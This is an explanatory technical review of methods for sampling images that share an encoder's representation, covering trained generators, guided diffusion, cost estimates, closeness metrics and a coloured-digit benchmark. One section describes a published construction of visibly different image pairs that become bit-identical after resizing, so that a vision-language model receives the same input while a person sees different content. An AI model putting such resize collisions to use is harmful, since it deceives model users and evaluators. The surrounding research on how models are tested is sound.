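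The training set usually has just one image for each h, so a generator that memorised these pairs would always return the same training photograph for a given h. To learn how images with the same h can vary, it has to use what images with similar but unequal representations have in common. Bordes and colleagues give some evidence that generators do this. Blending the representations of two photographs gave interpretable images, and the samples differed from the most similar photographs in the training set.

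An earlier model, IC-GAN, makes the problem easier by training on up to 50 nearest neighbours of each image in representation space. This provides plenty of examples, but the model learns to generate images from the neighbourhood of h instead of its fiber. This is a serious defect for studying invariances, since a feature may vary between samples only because it varies between neighbours with different representations.

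RCDM's images are realistic. At a resolution of 256 by 256, its FID was 19.0, compared with 26.8 for ADM and 20.8 for IC-GAN. Each figure compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Bordes and colleagues generated RCDM's images from representations of real images with a little noise added, whereas ADM received no information about any particular image, so the comparison with ADM is somewhat uneven. FID also does not measure whether a sample is close to the right fiber.

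RCDM has since been used to inspect a predictor as well as encoders. I-JEPA is a self-supervised model that learns to predict the representation of a hidden part of an image from the rest. Its developers trained an RCDM on the predictor's output, and the samples showed which properties of the hidden part it had predicted and which it had not.

### Adding the fiber loss to the training

Neither the loss of Rombach and colleagues nor that of Bordes and colleagues includes the representation of a generated image. Training makes the generator's outputs plausible given its input h, but does not include a check that φ maps them back to h.

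Rousselot and colleagues add that check to the objective:

L = L_model + λ ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²

L_model is the generator's usual loss, x̃ is an image it generates from φ(x) during training, and λ is the weight of the fiber loss. The gradient of the fiber loss passes back through φ, which stays fixed, into the generator. On the paper's coloured digits, adding the fiber loss brought the samples of several kinds of generator considerably closer to the fiber.

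Training must keep the generator's usual loss, because the fiber loss alone does not reward variety. An invertible network's usual loss does, because it heavily penalizes the model for making a real training image very improbable. But with a large λ, the fiber loss can outweigh it, and Rousselot and colleagues found a general trade-off between fidelity and consistency.

For a generator that produces an image in one pass, the fiber loss adds little compute to training. Each training step must also generate one extra image, pass it through φ, and compute the additional gradients.

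Training a diffusion model, by contrast, never produces a finished image. An ordinary training step picks one noise level and makes one prediction. Computing the fiber loss would require running the whole generation. With 100 denoising steps, that takes about 100 passes through the network instead of one, and the gradient has to be backpropagated through all of them. One could apply φ to Tweedie's estimate after a single pass, but at high noise the estimate's representation may be unlike that of any sharp image.

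Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models had the best consistency on the coloured digits. The generators that best capture the variety within a fiber therefore also need the most computation to bring their samples closer to it.

### Generators with fewer random numbers

The invertible network also can't keep all its samples on the fiber if h fixes part of the code. Since t can run in both directions, v must have as many numbers as the code, 128 in most of Rombach and colleagues' experiments. But the codes in such a fiber fill fewer than 128 dimensions. An invertible network can squash a 128-dimensional cloud of points very thin but not completely flat, so some of the random variation in v still moves samples off the fiber.

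Injective models are meant to avoid this. An injective function never gives two inputs the same output, but unlike an invertible one, it doesn't have to reach every possible output. It can therefore map a short list of random numbers onto a surface of the same low dimension inside a much larger space. In the grey example, two random numbers would be enough to reach every colour of brightness 100, and the generator would only have to learn where the flat surface lies.

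Rousselot and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to try injective models for this purpose. When trained without the fiber loss, most of these models came only marginally closer to the fiber than the full-dimensional versions. The injective models also worked better with a large λ, which is the more useful result because getting close to the fiber requires a large λ.

It is hard to choose how many random numbers to give the generator. In the coloured digits, the three background colour values can vary freely and determine the colour of the digit, so the fiber has three dimensions. Yet six random numbers worked best for all but one type of injective model. This may be partly because these fibers are not smooth surfaces. The rule that links the two colours makes the digit's colour jump when a background value passes the middle of its range, and a continuous function of three numbers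 cannot reproduce a jump. For a real encoder, nobody knows the dimension of the realistic part of a fiber, so one would have to find a good number by trial and error.

### A new generator for every encoder

The main drawback of all these methods is that a fiber model only works for the encoder it was trained with. The numbers in a representation have no fixed meaning, so the same numbers may mean something different in another encoder's representation. Bordes and colleagues had to train a separate RCDM for each representation they examined. They trained two for the same self-supervised model to compare its backbone (the main network) with its projector (a small network on top that users normally discard after training).

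Rousselot and colleagues estimate that training a model like RCDM on ImageNet takes about 14,000 minutes, or nearly ten days, on one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. This excludes time spent finding good training settings. Each sample then takes about 0.3 minutes. This much training may be acceptable for a finished encoder that many people use. But during development, when the encoder changes every few days, the generator would be out of date before it was ready. Training the generator can even take more compute than training the encoder.

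Sharing the autoencoder, as Rombach and colleagues did, was an early way to reduce the training needed for each encoder. *FeatInv* (2025) applies a similar idea to diffusion models. It keeps a pretrained Stable Diffusion model fixed and trains a ControlNet, an additional network whose outputs are added to the fixed model's internal values. A small convolutional network first converts the encoder's features into a form the diffusion model can use. The added networks still need training for each encoder, but they don't have to learn image generation from scratch.

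*FeatInv* also examines a different representation, the last feature map before pooling, which averages features over all positions in the image. RCDM usually receives the pooled vector instead. Because that vector is computed from the map, the map's fibers are smaller. For example, an object's position could be fixed within a fiber of the map but vary within a fiber of the pooled vector. Any comparison of how varied the two sets of samples are should account for this difference.

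*Generation as Reverse Encoding* introduces RevFlow, a model that generates the features of a shallower layer from those of a deeper one. It repeats this until it reaches a layer with enough detail for a decoder that returns a single image. The stages share most of their network, so each layer doesn't need a separate model. But they are all trained for one fixed encoder, so a second encoder would need a new model.

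*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) avoids a separately trained decoder because such a decoder's output depends on its own architecture and training data as well as on the representation. It instead works backwards using the encoder's derivatives at the original input. This removes the need to train a generator, but the result depends on more than h, because two images in the same fiber can have different derivatives and so different reconstructions. The method is therefore unsuitable for finding out what h alone leaves undetermined.

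## Generating samples by guiding a pretrained diffusion model

One can sample a fiber by taking a diffusion model that already produces realistic images and steering each generation towards the fiber, without training a new generator for each encoder. Lai and colleagues give the general method, which is to choose a function that measures how far an image is from meeting some condition and use its gradient to adjust the denoising steps. For fiber sampling, this function is the fiber loss, so examining a different encoder only requires replacing φ in it.

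*Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) had already used pretrained diffusion models to reconstruct a private photograph from its encoder features, to find out how much those features reveal.

Rousselot and colleagues use a guidance method called non-linear diffusion trajectory matching (NDTM). Pandey, Sofian and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models* and tested it on image-repair tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs.

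### One denoising step at a time

The sampler starts from pure noise x_T and counts down to a finished image x₀. At every step t, it first corrects the noisy image and then removes a little of the noise:

1. Set the correction u_t to zero. It has one number for each pixel value.
2. Add it to the noisy image with strength γ_t, which gives x_t + γ_t u_t.
3. Use the diffusion model and Tweedie's formula to estimate the clean image x̂₀ from this corrected noisy image.
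4. Encode the estimate and compute the fiber loss ‖φ(x̂₀) − h‖².
5. Compute how the loss would change with each number in u_t, passing the derivatives back through both the encoder and the diffusion model. Move u_t a small step against this gradient.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until u_t has taken N gradient steps.
7. Apply an ordinary denoising step to x_t + γ_t u_t. The result is x_{t−1}.

The main difference from pixel descent is that the gradient passes through the diffusion model on its way to the noisy image. Suppose the encoder is the grey converter and the diffusion model was trained only on grey pixels. To darken a pixel, pixel descent would lower red, green and blue in proportion to the weights (0.299, 0.587, 0.114). Green would fall the most, so the pixel would no longer be grey. But the diffusion model returns a grey estimate that depends only on the average of the three noisy values.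 Each value has the same effect on the estimate, so the gradient lowers all three equally.

In *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for an idealised case where all images lie in a flat subspace and the denoiser is perfect. The correction then lies in that subspace too. Guidance should therefore reduce the invisible pixel changes that spoil direct optimisation, but it may not remove them, because real images don't lie in a flat subspace and real denoisers are imperfect.

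### The full cost

The cost that the sampler minimises in step 5 has two more terms besides the fiber loss:

L = ‖φ(x̂₀) − h‖² + κ_t ‖u_t‖² + τ_t ‖s(x_t + γ_t u_t) − s(x_t)‖²

Here s is the diffusion model's estimate of the score, and κ_t and τ_t are weights.

The fiber loss, or terminal cost, pulls the finished image towards the fiber. Without it, the model would generate an image unrelated to the query. The control cost ‖u_t‖² keeps the correction small, because a large one could produce a noisy image unlike any in the diffusion model's training, and the estimate x̂₀ would then be unreliable. Even a small correction can change the model's prediction abruptly, so the last term, the score cost, penalises corrections that send the denoising in a very different direction.

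Pandey and colleagues derive both penalties from one principle. They compare the unguided process Q with the guided process P and look for the corrections that minimise

w_T E[Φ(x₀)] + D_KL(P ‖ Q).

Φ can be any loss computed on the finished image, here the fiber loss, and w_T is its weight. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two processes are identical and grows as they differ more.

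This divergence is a sum with one contribution per denoising step. Each step draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian distribution, and guidance shifts its mean but leaves its variance alone. For two such Gaussians, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the means. In DDIM, a common fast sampler, the mean is a·x_t + b·ε̂(x_t), where ε̂ is the predicted noise and the numbers a and b depend only on the step. The correction therefore shifts the mean by

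a γ_t u_t + b (ε̂(x_t + γ_t u_t) − ε̂(x_t)).

The first part is the correction itself. The second is the change that the correction causes in the predicted noise, which is proportional to the change in the score. The control cost penalises the squared length of the first part, and the score cost penalises the squared length of the second.

(Pandey and colleagues present the sum of the two squares as an upper bound on the square of the whole shift, but this needs a factor of 2. If both parts equal 1, the square of the whole is 4 and the sum of the squares is only 2. The slip hardly matters in practice, because users tune the weights anyway.)

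Rousselot and colleagues set τ_t to 0, which switches off the score cost, and κ_t, the weight on the control cost, to 10⁻⁴, values they found stable in most settings. This makes the control cost tiny. A correction of 0.1 to each of an image's 196,608 values raises it by only 0.2, whereas fiber losses for DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised encoder, are in the hundreds. The samples probably stay realistic for other reasons: each correction consists of a few small steps from zero, and the diffusion model denoises the image after each correction.

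The evidence from image repair is mixed. Pandey and colleagues switched off both penalties in their tuned settings for two tasks on face photographs. But when they deblurred ImageNet photographs, the images looked worse if the terminal cost was so large that the penalties had a negligible effect.

### Why the samples only approximate p(x|h)

Even a perfect solution to this minimisation problem would not sample exactly from p(x|h). If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the best possible corrections produce images with a probability proportional to

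p(x) exp(−w_T ‖φ(x) − h‖²).

This follows from a general identity that Wang and colleagues also use. Images on the fiber keep the relative probabilities they have under the prior. Images off the fiber become less likely but remain possible, and raising w_T concentrates the distribution around the fiber.

Finding these corrections would require optimising them all together and passing derivatives through the whole generation. Pandey and colleagues avoid this with two approximations.

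First, they choose the corrections greedily. At each step, the sampler looks for the u_t that would be best if all later steps were unguided. An early correction may therefore commit the image to a layout that matches h well while the image is blurry but cannot match it once the details appear. Pandey and colleagues argue that later corrections can compensate for poor early ones if they are flexible enough. That may be true of closeness to the fiber, but it does not guarantee the right probabilities, since some kinds of image may still turn up too often.

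Second, they replace the expected loss by the loss at the expected image:

E[‖φ(x₀) − h‖²] ≈ ‖φ(E[x₀]) − h‖²

where both averages run over the clean images that the current noisy image could come from. Suppose the encoder is the grey converter and the target brightness is 100. The current noisy pixel could equally well come from a clean pixel of brightness 50 or one of 150. The estimate then has brightness 100, so the right-hand side is zero and the sampler makes no correction. But both possible pixels miss the target by 50, so the expected loss is 2,500. As the noise decreases, the estimate settles near 50 or 150 and the loss rises, but by then much of the image may be fixed.

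A better diffusion model would not solve this problem. *Accelerating posterior sampling in Bayesian inverse problems with diffusion models* (2026) notes that using the expected image is still an approximation even if the score is exact.

Rousselot and colleagues measured the combined effect on their coloured digits. NDTM matched the intended distribution of background colours almost as well as a diffusion model trained for the encoder. It did worse when it guided a model trained on digits whose colour was independent of the background. They explain that guidance may then change the background to suit the digit.

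Part of that difference may be correct, however. Suppose 80% of backgrounds are blue and 20% are red, and the digit colour that fits each background is as common as that background. If the two colours are independent, 64% of images have a blue background with a fitting digit, and 4% have a red background with a fitting digit. Only these images can be on a fiber, and 64/68, or 94%, of them have a blue background. An exact sampler would also depart from 80%, because the prior has changed.

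### Matching the level of detail

On ImageNet, NDTM sometimes produced oversaturated images with too much texture. Rousselot and colleagues attribute this to the estimate x̂₀ being blurry early in generation, while the target h comes from a sharp photograph. To make the blurry estimate's representation match h, the sampler has to exaggerate colours and textures that the encoder responds to, and these exaggerations remain in the finished image.

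Their solution is to put the query image through the same process. At each step, they add noise to the query image x at the current noise level, which gives x′_t. They then estimate a clean image from x′_t with the diffusion model and encode that estimate. The terminal cost becomes

‖φ(E[x₀ | x_t]) − φ(E[x₀ | x′_t])‖².

At high noise, both estimates contain only coarse structure, so the sampler matches the layout first. As the noise decreases, the estimate from x′_t approaches the query image, and the target approaches h.

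Rousselot and colleagues compared random DINOv2 samples made with and without this change. Colours and textures looked like those of ordinary photographs with the change, but many did not without it. The comparison is by eye, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

Another option is to limit the strength of guidance while the noise is high. *Generative Priors Conditioned on Natural Language for Bayesian Inversion in PDEs* (2026) does this when reconstructing unknown quantities in physical equations. The crude early estimate also gave the data too much weight there and could make sampling diverge.

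The modified method needs the query image. The original needs only h, so it can sample from any chosen vector, such as the average of two representations, even if no known image maps to that vector.

The modification could also leak information about the query image. An encoder may discard a feature of a sharp photograph, but the blurred version is a different image, and its representation may still reveal that feature. The samples would then resemble the query more than the fiber requires, and we could wrongly conclude that the encoder keeps the feature.

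To test whether information leaked into the samples, Rousselot and colleagues gave 5,000 different digits the same background colour, and therefore the same digit colour. The encoder ignores these colours as long as they fit together, so the samples should show the full range of colours. A leak would make them cluster around the fixed colour. The distribution of colours was the same with and without fixing the background colour.

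This is good evidence against leakage for coloured digits. The background colour fills so many pixels that it is easy to estimate even under heavy noise, so the re-estimated digit should usually have fitting colours, even where its shape is blurred. The encoder can then remove the colours as it would from a sharp digit, so little should leak. A real encoder for photographs could be harder because it may respond quite differently to blurred images.

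For photographs, Rousselot and colleagues offer only a visual comparison. Their DINOv2 samples recover roughly as much of the query as those of Bordes and colleagues, whose generator receives only the representation. A more direct test would use a fiber sample that looks unlike the query as a new query. If no information beyond the representation leaks from the query into the samples, both queries should give the same distribution of samples, apart from small differences caused by their slightly different representations.

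### Settings that work

Rousselot and colleagues needed somewhat different settings from those that Pandey and colleagues used for image repair.

| Setting | Fiber sampling | Image repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps per correction, N | usually 4 to 8 | 2 to 15 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻³, falling to 0 over the generation | 0.01, falling to 0 over the gradient steps |
| Guidance strength, γ_t | varies, often strongest around steps 700 to 400 | constant, between 1 and 5 |
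| Weight of the control cost, κ_t | 10⁻⁴ | set by the noise schedule, or 0 |
| Weight of the score cost, τ_t | 0 | set by the noise schedule, or 0 |

The step numbers in the table count down from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). A sampler that takes 100 denoising steps uses only every tenth number. The best range for strong guidance depends on the diffusion model.

Raising γ_t again near the end of sampling can bring the samples still closer to the fiber. Rousselot and colleagues think this is because the textures match better. However, the correction may also add artificial patterns, and few denoising steps remain to remove them.

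Pandey and colleagues found that more gradient steps gave better repairs, but the running time grows in proportion to N. Increasing γ also helped, until the corrections overshot and the images got worse. Their plots of the corrections showed that early ones changed the overall structure of the image and later ones changed details such as edges. This suggests that layout errors need correcting early.

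### When training a generator becomes cheaper

Rousselot and colleagues estimate that a guided ImageNet sample takes 1.8 minutes on one A40 graphics processor, with 100 denoising steps and N = 5. Given the 14,000 minutes of training and 0.3 minutes per sample for a trained generator, the two methods take the same time for n samples when

1.8 n = 14,000 + 0.3 n,

so n = 14,000 / 1.5, or about 9,300 samples.

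| Samples for one encoder | Guidance | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 hours | 9.7 days |
| 1,000 | 30 hours | 9.9 days |
| 9,333 | 11.7 days | 11.7 days |
| 50,000 | 62.5 days | 20.1 days |

Most inspections by eye need far fewer than 9,300 samples. Guidance is especially useful for comparing encoders, because drawing 1,000 samples for each of ten encoders takes 12.5 days with guidance and about 99 days with trained generators. A trained generator makes more sense for detailed statistics on a single encoder.

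The estimate leaves out the search for good training settings. If that search takes as much compute as one more full training run, the break-even point doubles to about 18,700 samples. However, the estimate for guidance assumes that a suitable diffusion model already exists. For chest X-rays, Rousselot and colleagues had to train one themselves, a fairly small network of 18 million parameters, which they could then use for every X-ray encoder they examined.

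On the coloured digits, guided samples came much closer to the fiber, but the diffusion models trained for the encoder followed the intended distribution better. Rousselot and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by applying guidance to a model trained for the encoder, but they have not tried it.

### Other ways to guide the model

In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) also guide a pretrained diffusion model, in this case Stable Diffusion, towards a given representation. They compute the same squared distance between the target and the representation of the estimated clean image. They add the gradient of this distance, multiplied by a weight, directly to the predicted noise instead of using a separate correction u_t.

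A single pass of 1,000 denoising steps did not bring the images close enough to the target. Shirahama and colleagues therefore repeat each step by adding noise back and denoising again. They do this 1,000 times for each of the first five steps, when the layout forms, and eight times for each later step. The resulting 12,960 guided updates take about two and a half hours per image on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

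In a test on 200 photographs with a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images, the method's average squared distance to the target was 8.6, compared with 277 for RCDM and 70.7 for the nearest photograph in the dataset. These figures are for the best image from each run, which was not always the last.

The results show that guidance can match a representation closely, but they give little evidence about how varied the matching images are. Shirahama and colleagues ran their method twice on CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, to check that the distances were stable, but they did not study how the images from one representation differ. Their human raters scored images partly by resemblance to the original photograph, so a valid fiber sample with a different layout could get a low score.

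Rousselot and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to examine invariances by guiding pretrained models. Shirahama and colleagues had already used much the same mechanism, though mainly to see what a representation contains, so their claim to be first applies more to the purpose than to the technique.

Theirs appears to be the only alternative to NDTM discussed here with a published test on encoder representations. The results for the other methods come from other tasks.

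Wang and colleagues' method could reduce computing time because it computes gradients only at some steps and smooths them over time. With 25 denoising steps, it lowered the FID of an ImageNet diffusion model from 7.58 to 4.44. These experiments steered the model towards class labels, but the same formula accepts other objectives, so one could use the fiber loss instead.

*Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (2026) improves diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), an older and simpler method. DPS takes one gradient step per denoising step, using the loss at Tweedie's estimate. Pandey and colleagues found DPS unstable on images blurred by a neural network, with an FID of 347 on ImageNet versus 34 for NDTM. *Adaptive Moments* steadies the gradients with running averages, which usually takes a few extra lines of code.

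It also reports that some complex methods beat DPS on easy tasks but fall behind it when the condition contains less information about the image. A deep representation often contains less information about an image than a blurred copy does, so NDTM's large lead on blurred photographs may not carry over to fiber sampling. Testing this would require comparing the methods on the same encoder and queries.

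Other methods address the approximations themselves. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes OC-Flow, which optimises the corrections for all steps together instead of greedily. This takes more computation because it runs the whole generation repeatedly. OC-Flow is for flow-matching models, which learn a velocity that carries noise to an image. NDTM's version for these models penalises changes in the velocity instead of the score.

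Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the probabilities. It runs many generations in parallel, gives each a weight that compensates for errors in the guidance, and at intervals copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the result becomes exact as the number of parallel generations grows. With a target of 2,048 numbers, though, nearly all the weight may fall on a few generations, making many of the final samples near copies of each other.

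*Noise, Denoise, Correct* (2026) works on one image at a time. Each step adds noise to the current image, denoises it into a new one, and accepts or rejects the new image according to how well it fits the target. If the denoiser is perfect, the images eventually follow the exact target distribution. The method needs no derivatives of the encoder, so it could work even on an encoder that we can only query over the internet. But most large changes to an image would probably move it away from the fiber and be rejected, so exploring a fiber could take a very long time.

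All of these methods also face a theoretical limit. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* cites a 2024 result by Gupta and colleagues that assumes one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, a diffusion model can sample quickly from some image priors, but no fast method can sample from them even approximately when conditioned on a noisy linear measurement. No guidance method can therefore be both fast and accurate for every prior and encoder. The result concerns specially constructed cases, and photographs may be much easier.

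## Measuring how close a sample is to the fiber

None of these samplers lands exactly on the fiber, so anyone who draws conclusions from the samples needs to know how far off they are. The usual measure is the fiber loss, the same quantity that guidance minimises:

L = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²

Here x is the query image and x̃ is the sample. If the query has the representation (2, 0, 5) and the sample has (1, 0, 7), the loss is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5.

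The loss compares representations rather than pixels. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that someone studying invariances wants an image that looks different from the query but has the same representation, so a measure of visual similarity would penalise the most informative samples.

### Why the raw value means little

Whether a fiber loss of 5 is large depends on the scale and length of the representation. Multiplying every number in the representation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves all the predictions and fibers unchanged but makes every fiber loss 100 times as large. If every number is off by 0.5, the loss is 512 for a representation of 2,048 numbers and 1.25 for one of five.

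Rousselot and colleagues report an average loss of 273 for samples from DINOv2 fibers and 34.8 for samples from Inception fibers. These losses are 22% and 28%, respectively, of the loss of the nearest photograph in the dataset, so the DINOv2 samples are slightly closer by this measure.

Mahendran and Vedaldi expressed their errors as a share of the average distance between the representations of two test photographs. On this scale, their reconstructions from HOG, a hand-designed summary of edge directions, had an error of 28%, compared with 66% for an earlier method. They used plain distances rather than squared ones, so an error of 10% on their scale would be 1% if the distances were squared.

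Dividing by one overall number does not fix differences of scale within the representation. Suppose an encoder for chest X-rays outputs the brightness of the image, on a scale of hundreds, and a 0 or 1 for the side of the chest the heart is on. A sample with the correct brightness but the heart on the wrong side has a loss of 1, while a sample with the heart on the correct side that is 3 units too bright has a loss of 9. One can divide each output by its standard deviation across many images, but this also magnifies outputs that are mostly noise.

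If a program computes a weighted sum of the representation, with weights w, its results for the sample and the query differ by at most ‖w‖ √L, where L is the loss. For the DINOv2 samples, √273 is about 16.5, so a score whose weights have length 0.1 could change by up to 1.65. Whether that is acceptable depends on how close the score is to the decision threshold.

### Cosine distance

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. It ignores their length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at cosine distance 0, although their squared Euclidean distance is 25. Cosine distance is the right choice if later programs use only the direction, as many image search engines do. Another option in that case is to scale all representations to length 1, which makes the squared Euclidean distance twice the cosine distance. But if a later layer uses the length, two representations at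 cosine distance 0 can produce different outputs.

Cosine distance can also make all representations look close. If they share a large common part, the angles between them are tiny. For example, the cosine distance between (100, 3) and (100, −3) is only 0.002, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. Subtracting the average representation before computing the distance removes the problem.

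### Class probabilities

When the encoder under study is a classifier, one can compare its predictions directly. Rousselot and colleagues did this for chest X-ray classifiers that give a separate probability for each of five findings. They added up the absolute differences:

Σ_c |p_c(x) − p_c(x̃)|

In the random examples shown, the sum was below 1%. The sum is easier to interpret than a fiber loss, but it can hide large changes in the logits, the scores from which the classifier computes each probability. Very low logits all give probabilities close to 0, and very high logits all give probabilities close to 1.

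| Logit for the query | Logit for the sample | Squared difference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 16 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 9.9 percentage points |

The fiber loss is 100 times as large in the upper row, but the probability changes about 40 times as much in the lower one. The lower row is therefore the worse mismatch if a doctor will see only the probabilities, while the upper row is worse if another program will use the logits. Neither measure compares the layers before the last, which may represent the two images quite differently.

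### Ranks

Bordes and colleagues use ranks, which don't require choosing a scale. They encode a generated image and sort the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set by how close their representations are to that of the generated image. The query is one of these photographs, and the rank is its position in the sorted list. A rank of 1 means that the sample's representation is closer to the query's than to any other photograph's. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank.

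| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Network trained on labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The first four encoders are self-supervised. For the network trained on labels, a minority of poor samples must be pulling the mean rank up to 5.65. Its mean reciprocal rank is 0.69, which is possible only if at least 38% of the samples have rank 1. If the query usually came fifth or sixth, the mean reciprocal rank would be about 0.18.

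The generator may not be the cause of high ranks. Bordes and colleagues point out that training on labels pushes a whole class of images towards similar representations, whereas self-supervised training pushes individual images apart. In a crowded region, even a small error can put several photographs ahead of the query, so a high rank can accompany a small loss.

A perfect rank can also accompany a large loss. Suppose the query has the representation (0, 0), the nearest other photograph has (10, 0), and a sample has (0, 20). The sample is twice as far from the query as the other photograph is, but it still has rank 1 because it is 20 from the query and about 22.4 from the other photograph. In 2,048 dimensions, a sample can drift away from all the photographs at once in many directions. Rank 1 is guaranteed only if the sample's distance to the query is less than half the distance from the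 query to the nearest other photograph. For DINO and SimCLR, Bordes and colleagues also show distances for example images, where the samples were closer to the query than any training photograph was. The good ranks of these two encoders are therefore probably not caused by samples drifting away from all the photographs.

### Why generated images do not match exactly

In theory, a fiber is infinitely thin. A colour drawn at random from a continuous cube has zero probability of having a brightness of exactly 100, because the colours with that brightness form a flat surface, which has no volume.

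In practice, images and representations are discrete. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes up 1,572,864 bits at 8 bits per value, and a representation of 2,048 numbers takes up 65,536 bits at 32 bits each. There are vastly more possible images than representations, so enormous numbers of images must share a representation down to the last bit, but they are hard to find. Even if a very good sampler had a 1 in 10 chance of matching each of the 2,048 numbers exactly, independently of the others, its chance of matching all of them would be 1 in 10²⁰⁴⁸.

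For the grey converter, arithmetic is enough. Its weights are 299, 587 and 114 thousandths. Changing red by 4, green by −10 and blue by 41 changes the brightness by

4 · 299 − 10 · 587 + 41 · 114 = 1,196 − 5,870 + 4,674 = 0

thousandths. The grey (100, 100, 100) and the violet (104, 90, 141) therefore both have a brightness of exactly 100.

### Exact collisions before the encoder

The same kind of arithmetic works on software that people use. A model that answers questions about images usually resizes each image before encoding it, and many resizing programs store their weights as integers. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) uses these integer weights to build pairs of visibly different images that become bit-for-bit identical after resizing.

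Take bicubic resizing, a common method, at half the original width. Each new column is a weighted sum of eight old ones, with weights proportional to

−3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3.

The next new column uses the same weights, moved two columns to the right. Adding 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four neighbouring old columns leaves every new column unchanged, as long as the pattern starts on the correct one of every two columns. If the four columns fall under the middle four weights, the sum changes by 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0. If they fall under the first four, it changes by −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it visible, and repeating it over several rows produces a small mark that the resizing erases completely.

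In one example, an image contains three such marks and its partner contains two. A person asked to count the marks would give different answers, but the model receives the same input both times. Cakiroglu and colleagues built 45 pairs for three models and confirmed that every pair matched exactly. None of 147 control attempts matched. On the 18 pairs where they could compare the models' scores, the difference was exactly zero.

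Such patterns exist for every resizing program of this type that shrinks an image, but they may be too large for pixel values between 0 and 255. For example, halving an image with the Lanczos method would require a change of at least 63,150. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked 20 bicubic configurations and could build pairs for 17 of them, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor. They proved that their construction cannot work for the other three.

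They also explain why a near match can't replace an exact one. If two inputs to a model differ at all, some program can tell them apart perfectly, such as one that checks only a number that differs. If the inputs are identical, every program has exactly a 50% chance of telling which image it received. So no similarity threshold, however strict, can prove that information is missing. Near matches are easy to produce by accident. When Cakiroglu and colleagues computed 72 patterns with ordinary decimal numbers and rounded them to whole pixel values, about 1% of the output values differed, and none of the pairs matched exactly.

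Like those 72 patterns, a fiber sample with a small loss shows only that the encoder represents a difference weakly, if at all. This is enough for many purposes, since an ordinary classifier won't detect a trace that appears only in the last decimal places.

The exact pairs show only what the resizing removes, which is fine striped detail, not what the encoder has learned to ignore. Natural images are seldom a suitable size, so Cakiroglu and colleagues had to resize 200 benchmark images to test the method. Only 48 gave matching pairs at the chosen contrast, and the marks were clearly legible in 8. The construction is also impossible if the model receives images at their original size. A fiber sampler that generates images at the encoder's input size skips the resizing, so its samples would not show what resizing removes.

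### Testing consistency with pooled samples

Low fiber losses say nothing about whether the samples cover the fiber in the right proportions. The pooled test, which checks whether samples from many fibers together follow the prior, relies on the identity

p(x) = ∫ p(x|h) p(h) dh,

where p(h) is the distribution of representations of images drawn from p(x). The queries must therefore come from that same prior. With queries from an unusual dataset, even a perfect sampler would fail.

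Rousselot and colleagues compared the pooled samples with ImageNet photographs using FID. If each image had only one feature, FID would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the feature in the two sets and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. The full version does the same for 2,048 features and also includes the correlations between them. Without guidance, the diffusion model had an FID of 26.2, and when guided to DINOv2 fibers it had 28.3. Guidance therefore made the pooled images only slightly less like ImageNet.

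This is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors in different fibers can cancel. Suppose brightness 100 and brightness 150 are equally common, and each fiber should be half red and half green. A sampler that returns only reds for 100 and only greens for 150 is wrong on both fibers, but the pooled colours are still half red and half green. FID also misses differences that Inception's representation leaves out.

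### A benchmark with known fibers

To test consistency fiber by fiber, Rousselot and colleagues use their coloured digits, which they made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. Each pixel has an ink value x between 0 and 1 (full ink). They colour the digits separately in the red, green and blue channels. For each channel they draw a random background value c, also between 0 and 1, and set the digit value to c + 0.5, subtracting 1 if the result reaches 1 or more. A pixel between background and full ink gets a mixture:

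colour = (1 − x) · c + x · ((c + 0.5) mod 1)

Once c is known, one can solve for the ink:

x = (colour − c) / (((c + 0.5) mod 1) − c)

The denominator is 0.5 when c is below 0.5, and −0.5 otherwise. The encoder under study applies this inverse and then compresses the result with an almost lossless autoencoder. Its fibers therefore contain the same digit in every permitted colouring.

Here is one pixel with an ink value of 0.8 on two different backgrounds:

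| Background c | Digit value | Colour of the pixel | Recovered ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 · 0.7 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.30 | (0.30 − 0.7) / −0.5 = 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.50 | (0.50 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8 |

The pixel looks different in the two pictures, but the encoder recovers the same ink from both.

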